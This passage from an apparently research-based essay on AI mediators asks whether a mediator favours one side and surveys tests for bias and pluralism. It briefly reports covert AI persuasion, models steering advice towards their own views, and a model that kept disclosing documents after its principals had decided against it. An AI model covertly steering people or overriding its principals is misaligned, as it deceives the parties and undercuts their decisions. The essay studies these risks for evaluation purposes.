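These chatbots were persuading people, not mediating between them. A persuader succeeds if one person moves towards a chosen position, whereas a mediator succeeds if several people who disagree find terms they can accept, which they may do without changing their minds. The experiments show how much an AI system can influence people when told to, but not how much it influences them when it is trying to be even-handed. Opinions in the Habermas Machine's groups did converge, but the participants were also reading one another's reasons, which may have contributed.

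The small covert effect shouldn't reassure the residents much. Velez and colleagues' chatbot rarely had a chance to influence people because they seldom talk about basic income, whereas the residents would talk to their mediator about little except the barrier, so a biased mediator would have a chance to influence them in every session. It might do so even without instructions, since *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions.

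The large open effect doesn't carry over directly either. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because most Americans have no firm view of it, and participants in both studies had little to lose by changing their answers. A descendant who has visited the same grave for forty years will probably be harder to persuade, though neither study included anyone like her.

The fading of the effect is less comforting in mediation than in politics. A voter whom a chatbot persuaded in March may have returned to her old view by November, but if a descendant signs an agreement in March and digging starts in April, changing her mind in the summer doesn't help. A cooling-off period before the agreement takes effect would give some protection. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation and again months later, so their results don't show whether two weeks would be long enough.

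Their findings about volume also suggest keeping the mediator's replies short as a precaution. If the elderly descendant writes two lines and the mediator answers with 300 words on flood levels, the length of the reply may sway her even if nobody intended it to. Shorter replies would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the AI that wrote at human length was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

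### Reflection before the discussion

An AI system could also help people think and then leave them to talk to each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

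- They talked to an AI system that helped them reflect on their view.
- They answered similar questions alone, in writing.
- They watched an unrelated video.

The three members of each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without any AI involved.

The developers instructed the reflection system not to persuade users, praise or criticise their position, or try to make them less extreme. It could ask users about the main reason for their view, help them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and invite them to consider how an opponent might reason. It kept each reply to two or three sentences.

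Groups that had used the AI had better discussions than groups that had watched the video. The average difference was 0.31 standard deviations, so about 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the middle video group. The advantage over groups that had reflected alone was 0.27 standard deviations. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed, where the advantage over the video was 0.38. Groups without opposing views did about equally well in all three conditions.

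A language model scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. The same model had guided the reflection, so it might have favoured habits it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages, and they report good agreement.

During the reflection stage, 30 per cent of the AI group changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who reflected alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far and, on average, in the same direction. The AI conversations seem to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that their system didn't systematically steer people,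 but grant that a carefully designed "neutral" system could still steer people on other topics.

This approach would avoid several of the problems above for the ten residents. A reflection system doesn't carry messages, so it can't soften or withhold them, and it has no draft to promote. But the residents would still need someone to write the terms. The trial measured how well people talked for ten minutes, not whether they settled anything, and the participants were strangers who would never have to live with the result. Even the system's questions reflect assumptions about how people ought to think, and the elder who objected to private interviews might object to the questions for the same reason.

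### Consent, disclosure and exit

Consent is the most direct answer to the charge of paternalism, because Dworkin's definition applies only when consent is missing. The ten residents could agree beforehand that the mediator will remove insults from messages. For any further change, it can show the writer its version and ask whether to send it. Each resident has to consent for herself, since a vote of the six can't authorise the mediator to rewrite what the four say.

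People can also consent to too much guidance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked for permission and approval on matters such as spending, dating and careers. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do without directing them back to their own values, and they often adopted its standards as their own. The users had asked for this advice, so it wasn't clearly paternalistic, but a descendant who deferred to the mediator like this would no longer be settling the dispute herself. If she asks what she ought to do about the graves, the mediator can help her work out what matters to her instead of giving a verdict.

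A mediator may also check that consent is real. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. Someone who can't make him understand the danger may hold him back until it is clear that he knows about it, but must then let him cross if he wants to. Dworkin calls this soft paternalism, and many people accept it even if they reject other kinds. A mediator could ask a descendant to explain the reburial clause in her own words before she signs, and accept her signature if she understands it.

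Disclosing a hidden influence ends the deception, but the influence often remains. Breakey points out that rational manipulation works only while the listener doesn't know about it. When a court tells jurors that it will exclude certain evidence, they at least know that they aren't hearing everything, and a mediator could give the residents a similar warning. But Dworkin describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default option was just as effective after patients learned that it had been made the default because defaults usually influence people's choices. Telling the residents that the mediator always describes B first is therefore a poor substitute for changing the order.

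Exit protects people who notice a problem and are able to leave. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that a nudge has to be easy to refuse because people who reject it may well have good reasons. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users of the covert chatbot were somewhat more likely to find it biased and less inclined to keep using it afterwards, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks. The researchers were paying them to take part, and the residents may have an even stronger reason to stay if leaving means another winter without a wall. Exit would protect them better if anyone could move to a human mediator without restarting the process.

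### Whether a non-directive mediator abandons the weaker party

A mediator that only asks questions is unlikely to impose an outlook, but it may not help a party who is badly prepared. Li and colleagues report some encouraging evidence that reflecting with the AI raised the quality of contributions at every level, whereas reflecting alone mainly helped people who were already among the best speakers. A descendant who struggles to put her case into words might therefore gain from questions alone.

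Being less articulate is only one kind of weakness, though. The trial gave everyone the same factual briefing, and nobody had a lawyer, more money or the power to outvote the others. When a user asked the reflection system for a fact, it suggested that she look it up. That works for someone who knows what to look for. Suppose the law gives families thirty days to object to the removal of a grave, and the six know this because one of them is a solicitor. The elderly descendant won't learn about the deadline from questions about her assumptions. A mediator that knew about it and kept quiet to stay non-directive would be withholding information she has a right to.

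The mediator can tell her about the deadline without taking her side or doubting her judgement. It can send all ten residents the same plain list of their legal rights, offer each one help with writing a statement, and tell them where to find free advice from someone who works only for them. She can turn any of this down, and because everyone receives the same offer, it doesn't single her out as someone who can't cope. It is up to her and her adviser whether she should use the thirty days to object.

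## Testing whether a mediator favoured one outlook

If the mediator drafts option B and the residents adopt it, the draft alone can't show whose outlook produced it. The residents' own reasons may have led to it, or the mediator may have favoured the wall from the start. Asking the mediator isn't enough, because a model can describe its own values incorrectly, so someone has to test it from outside.

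One dispute among ten people yields too little data for most tests. A town or a developer would do better to try the system beforehand on many disputes, with volunteers playing the parties. The tester would:

1. swap the sides' positions and compare the drafts,
2. measure how far each side approves,
3. measure which way opinions move,
4. repeat all of this with other wordings and other models.

### Swapping the sides

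For the swap, the tester gives the mediator the same kinds of opinion as in the barrier dispute but reverses the numbers, so that six people favour the graves and four favour the wall. Readers who don't know which run each draft came from then score it from 0 (everything the safety side wants) to 100 (everything the descendants want).

An even-handed mediator should produce mirror images, such as 30 and 70. Suppose the drafts come out at 30 and 50 instead:

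- lean = (30 + 50) / 2 − 50 = −10, or 10 points towards safety, whoever is in the majority
- pull of the majority = (50 − 30) / 2 = 10 points

The swap shows that half of the first draft's 20-point distance from the middle came from the mediator. Someone who saw only that draft might attribute the whole distance to the six outnumbering the four.

The tester can also swap which side writes first, which side writes more fluently, and who is talking to the system. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief, so a summary requested by one of the six might differ from one requested by a descendant.

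A swap can reveal that the mediator leaned towards one side, but it can't show that the lean was unjustified. A reader might think the ten points towards safety were correct, because floods kill people and reburials don't. The test also misses anything the two runs have in common, such as a failure to mention raising the houses.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic uses a test called Paired Prompts, similar to the swap test, to check whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. An automated version covers thousands of prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the evaluation considers how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer. In November 2025 the company reported scores of 95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94 for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for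 Meta's Llama 4, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, so its own answers were among those it graded. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter reading is better for testing a mediator, because a system that gives the six a worked-out argument and the four a polite acknowledgement hasn't treated them alike.

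OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* examines how bias appears in realistic, open-ended conversations. It covers only text responses and excludes behaviour tied to web search, which a mediator might well use to find flood reports. In October 2025 the company reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. According to the summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's entry of the same name, the bias usually took the form of personal opinions, uneven coverage or charged language, and the GPT-5 models showed 30 per cent less of it than their predecessors.

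Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The firms that published them were also under political pressure to look neutral. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Anthropic released its testing tool for others to use, which eases this concern somewhat, and it conceded that nobody agrees on how to define or measure political bias. In training, Anthropic also rewards Claude for answering so that nobody could tell whether it is conservative or liberal, but a model could learn to do that perfectly and still give graves too little weight.

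### Maximum equal approval

Another way to test a mediator is to ask the people it is supposed to represent. In 2025, Stray proposed judging an AI's answer on a controversial topic by the percentage of people on each side who say it fairly includes their perspective. Under his proposal, that percentage should be as high as possible and the same on both sides. He took the idea partly from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe opposing views in ways that the people who hold them can accept as accurate.

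Stray and colleagues later made this a formal definition. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval of a response *y*, and let *P* be the Pareto frontier, here the responses that no alternative beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The maximum equal approval response is:

the *y* in *P* with the smallest *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂)

Here *f* measures imbalance. Stray and colleagues use the difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, but a ratio would also work, as would a rule that raises the lower score as far as possible. If the frontier is continuous and runs from responses that favour one side to those that favour the other, all three give the same point, where the two scores are equal. Continuity is a reasonable assumption for wording, since a writer can shift a paragraph's emphasis gradually. It is less reasonable for settlements, because some choices, such as whether to move a grave, have no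 middle option.

To test the definition, the researchers built PARETO, a dataset of 208,152 ratings from 7,434 Americans. It covers 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they collected ten questions ranging from neutral to strongly charged, nearly all from Reddit posts. They generated eight responses to each question. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, which gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended with the trade-offs without choosing a side. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

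Each participant gave their own position on four issues, read one response on each without knowing which model had written it, and rated seven statements. The main one was "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 0 is "strongly disagree", 0.5 is neutral, 0.75 is "agree" and 1 is "strongly agree", so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68 per cent approved. These are the averages over all 20 issues:

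| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
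| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

GPT's default answer has a gap of 0.12 in favour of liberals. Grok's default answer and the balanced response both have a gap of 0.01, so they would do equally well on a test of equality alone. But the balanced response scores 0.08 higher than Grok's with both sides. Grok's answer scores 0.60 with conservatives, the same as GPT's, and 0.11 lower than GPT's with liberals, so its gap is smaller only because it pleases liberals less. This is why the definition considers only responses on the frontier, which Grok's default reached on 5 per cent of issues and the balanced response on 85 per cent.

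Averaging across issues can also obscure bias on individual issues. Grok favoured the liberal side on abortion and affirmative action and the conservative side on deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these differences partly cancel out in an average. Similarly, a mediator that favoured safety in one town and tradition in the next might look neutral overall, even though it was biased in both towns.

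### What balance costs

On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides, although they disagreed about the issue. When people got a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own case, average approval fell only a little, from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals.

The balanced response did much worse on some issues. It lost 26 per cent of conservatives' approval on abortion, and 14 per cent of liberals' approval on moving money from the police to social services. Each side had received a paragraph, so Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". A descendant might feel the same about a summary that gives a respectful paragraph to moving the graves without ceremony. Balance therefore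 seems likely to lose the most approval in the disputes where people most need a mediator.

Responses to charged questions also got lower approval than responses to neutral ones, and the ten residents will probably not phrase their questions neutrally. Some participants who disliked a response complained that it applied cost-benefit reasoning to a moral problem, which they found dehumanising.

PARETO tests answers to questions, not mediation. Participants imagined that someone had asked the question, then read a response of about 150 words. They did not have to negotiate, sign anything or live beside the other side afterwards. Approving an account of a dispute also differs from accepting terms to settle it, and the balanced response proposes no terms. The method would be most useful for checking a mediator's summary of the dispute before the mediator drafts a settlement.

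Even then, a group of ten is too small for fine comparisons. If one of the four descendants changes a rating by one step on the five-point scale, their average changes by about 0.06, which is as large as the gap in Claude's default. The residents could use the ratings to detect a summary that one side rejects, but not to measure a slight lean toward one side.

### Objections to equal approval

People may approve of an answer because it suits them, even if it isn't fair. In PARETO, participants thought a response that argued only their own side was about as fair as a balanced one. Their agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2 per cent lower for the balanced response. So if the six call a draft fair, that is hardly evidence of how it treats the four.

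Stray and colleagues reply that ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion rise and fall together, as earlier research on news also found, and that approval correlates with trust in the AI. They think neutrality exists to maintain trust on both sides, so approval measures what they care about. Their definition also requires approval from both sides, so low scores from the four would count against a draft that the six loved. This answers the worry about self-serving ratings well, but everyone could still trust a mediator that overlooks something the descendants were entitled to.

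A related objection is that treating unequal sides equally preserves the inequality. But a minority is often the less powerful side, and equal approval gives it as much weight as the majority. Openly favouring the weaker side would also drive the other side away from a shared source, and people often dispute which side is weaker. In the barrier case, equal approval helps the descendants, because four people count for as much as six. However, a rule for rating text can't offset the advantage the six have because one of them is a solicitor.

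Someone also has to decide which sides count. In PARETO, the researchers chose one survey question for each issue and divided people by their answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that what an evaluation measures depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them relevant and how those judges handled disagreement.

Stray and colleagues accept that this is hard and suggest finding the sides from the distribution of opinion. With *n* people and *k* sides, proportionally representative clustering guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. Groups get places according to their size, whether or not an expert finds their ideas plausible. But if the ten residents are divided into two sides, a group needs five members, so the four descendants fall short. With three sides, a group needs four members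 (10/3 rounded up), so they qualify. The descendant who privately wants a dry house would be guaranteed a place only with ten sides. Whoever picks *k* can therefore still decide who gets left out.

The remaining objection is that balance can mislead people about facts. If a survey shows that option C would fail in the first big flood, a summary that gives equal space to people who deny it will misinform its readers. Stray and colleagues answer that they chose issues about values, and that most real controversies mix values with facts. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would lower approval of any response that used them and push AI systems towards accuracy.

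It probably works for errors that an opponent can spot, but it can't work for errors that both sides believe. People in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. It is safer to have an engineer establish the strength of C and to use approval ratings only for what the residents still dispute.

### Counting the viewpoints that a summary covers

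A summary can satisfy two sides and omit a third. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure this with what they call the OvertonScore, after the "Overton window", their term for all the reasonable answers to a question:

coverage = viewpoints whose holders feel represented / all viewpoints in the window

The OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints that a model's responses cover across many questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that covered only two of them would score 0.33, but if 61 per cent of people held one and 5 per cent held the other, its weighted score would be 0.66.

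Suppose two of the four descendants reject any reburial, one would accept a reburial that the family controls, and one wants a dry house. A summary that represents only the six and the two descendants who reject reburial would cover two of the four viewpoints, for a score of 0.5, and eight of the ten people, for a weighted score of 0.8. A tester would see from the large difference that the summary had dropped people with few allies.

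To find the viewpoints, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,208 Americans write opinions on some of 60 questions and vote on one another's. A program then grouped people who voted alike. The participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, and a group counted as represented if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Even when only one of the eight models had to represent a group, the combined score was just 0.69. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason not to assume that a long, careful answer represents everyone.

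The OvertonScore and equal approval can conflict. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a perspective always improves the OvertonScore but may lower approval from another group or make the answer too long. A mediator could use the OvertonScore to check that its account is complete and equal approval to check that it isn't slanted.

Looking neutral doesn't ensure good coverage either. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between the OvertonScore and perceived neutrality for the seven models and 15 questions that also appeared in a separate study of political slant. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a generic centrist answer offends few people while representing the views of few.

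Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried replacing the human raters with a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced the ratings for only one of the eight models at a time, so the other seven scores in each ranking still came from people. Comparing all eight predicted scores with the human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranks seventh in the human results but first in the predicted ones. A tester can use such a judge to screen early versions of a mediator, as the researchers suggest, but should collect human ratings before drawing conclusions.

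### Which way opinions move

A mediator might write a balanced summary and still persuade one side to adopt the other's view. To detect this, the tester has volunteers score the options before and after the mediation, and compares how far each side's scores moved. If the volunteers playing the descendants move 20 points towards the wall and the others don't move at all, the tester needs to find out why.

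Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The researchers asked the models to converse and include their own "subjective thoughts", but did not ask them to persuade. People of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A tester should look for this pattern, in which people move in the same direction whatever they believed at the start.

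But Stray thinks good arguments ought to change minds, so he doesn't treat such a shift as proof of bias. He objects only if it came from something like omitting key information. The tester can partly separate the two explanations with a comparison group that reads the same survey and opinions without a mediator. If that group moves equally far, the material accounts for the change. Otherwise, the tester should read the logs to see what the mediator kept repeating and what it left out.

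Running the swapped version also helps show why volunteers changed their positions. Those who move towards whichever side has six members are probably responding to the majority, while those who move towards the wall in both versions may be responding to the mediator.

This test misses any bias that works without changing people's views. If the mediator wrongly told the four that no better terms were available, they could sign B with their views unchanged. Volunteers playing descendants will also give up the graves more easily than people whose mothers are buried there.

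### Other wordings, other models

The results so far could all depend on how the tester phrased the dispute. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested how much wording matters when AI agents face moral dilemmas. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak and must either intervene at once or wait for legal review. In another, an agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent must decide how openly to answer a question about the company's data policies.

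The researchers worded each scenario five ways, keeping every morally relevant detail, and combined each wording with five levels of stakes. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times on nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. The change exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario for eight of the nine models.

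If rewording can move a model that far, a single pair of swapped drafts is very weak evidence that it favours one outlook. The ten-point lean in the example above could come from the phrasing alone. A more convincing test might use five wordings of each version and run each wording 20 times, for a total of 200 drafts per model, to see whether the lean persists across wordings.

Libert and colleagues also check that a model's choices move consistently as the stakes rise, that they aren't close to a coin flip, and that the model takes an option when everyone affected prefers it and the relevant authority permits it. A mediator doesn't need to be decisive, because it shouldn't be deciding, but the last check matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave transparency so much weight that it chose to disclose policy details even after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had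 asked to read the policy online. A mediator with that habit could keep defending a principle that all ten residents had agreed to set aside.

However, a mediator that favoured the same side in every wording would also score well on stability. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for restraint 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Both scored among the highest for that scenario, because the method rewards models for holding to any principle consistently. The study also covers only three scenarios, each with a forced choice between two actions, so it is better evidence that tests need to include rewordings than of how much a mediator's drafts would vary.

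Repeating the test on other models can show that a lean is specific to one system. Agreement among models is harder to interpret, because they may share a lean. Four of the five default answers in PARETO leaned liberal on average, so a tester who compared only those four might have concluded that none leaned.

### What models put first when values conflict

Researchers can ask models directly to choose between values, rather than wait for a lean to appear in a draft. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) summarises earlier audits of this kind as finding that models have structured priorities, which depend on how researchers elicit them.

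*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) shows how large that dependence is. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security (safety and stability) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion). They gave ten models a standard questionnaire about abstract values and then 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how strongly it expressed a given value.

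When asked for a decision without an assigned role, GPT-5.2 ranked security first and Qwen3-Max ranked it third, while both ranked tradition sixth. The setting changed these priorities. When the models went from the questionnaire to concrete conflicts, tradition's score rose in all ten models, by 0.78 points on average. But when the prompt required an immediate choice, ruled out compromise and included a warning that delay would bring disaster, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 points on average, and tradition fell in nine, with an average change of −0.54.

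In the burial ground dispute, if one of the six tells the mediator that the river is rising and the town must decide by Friday, the urgency alone might shift the draft towards the wall. A tester could check by running the same dispute with and without the deadline. The audit doesn't show how large the shift would be, because none of its questions made a model choose between security and tradition. Zhang and colleagues used only pairs of values that Schwartz's theory places in opposition, and the theory treats these two as neighbours.

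The models were also easy to steer. Zhang and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with prompts to argue for or against a value, and the answers moved in the expected order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. This is encouraging for a mediator that has to make the best case for each side in turn, but there may be some positions it can't argue for. *POW* (2025), an audit of which political views models will argue for, found that most would not or could not present authoritarian arguments of the left or right, or views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. They readily presented views more extreme than their left-liberal defaults. A model would argue less well for a party whose outlook is outside its range than for the other parties.

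Audits in medicine show why a modest lean can still matter. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave models and a panel of American physicians cases with two defensible recommendations, each favouring some values over others. The models often acknowledged the values on both sides, but their choices were highly consistent when the same question was repeated, even on cases that sharply divided the physicians. This is compatible with the instability Libert and colleagues found, because it is much easier for a model to stay consistent when a question is repeated than when it is reworded.

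The models' priorities differed substantially from one another, and most tended to fall within the range of the physicians'. But Chandak and colleagues warn that if one model were used everywhere, its particular priorities would affect patients at scale. Similarly, a hundred towns that use the same AI mediator may all get settlements that lean the same way, whereas a hundred human mediators would lean in many different ways. No town could discover the shared lean by examining its own settlement.

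Acknowledging both sides is also weak evidence of pluralism. A University of Haifa study, *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026), presented a series of value conflicts to 335 people and to four chatbots, with 120 chatbot runs in total. It measured "both/and reasoning", the ability to see merit in several perspectives, separately from the willingness to preserve differences. The chatbots scored significantly higher than people on both/and reasoning. On willingness to preserve differences, they scored about the same as people overall and notably lower on some morally charged issues, such as capital punishment. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralistic of the four and ChatGPT 4o the least, though both models are now old.

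A tester who judged the mediator by how warmly it described each side could therefore be too generous. The tester would learn more by giving the mediator a dispute in which the four still object at the end, asking for a final text, and checking whether that text still includes their objection.
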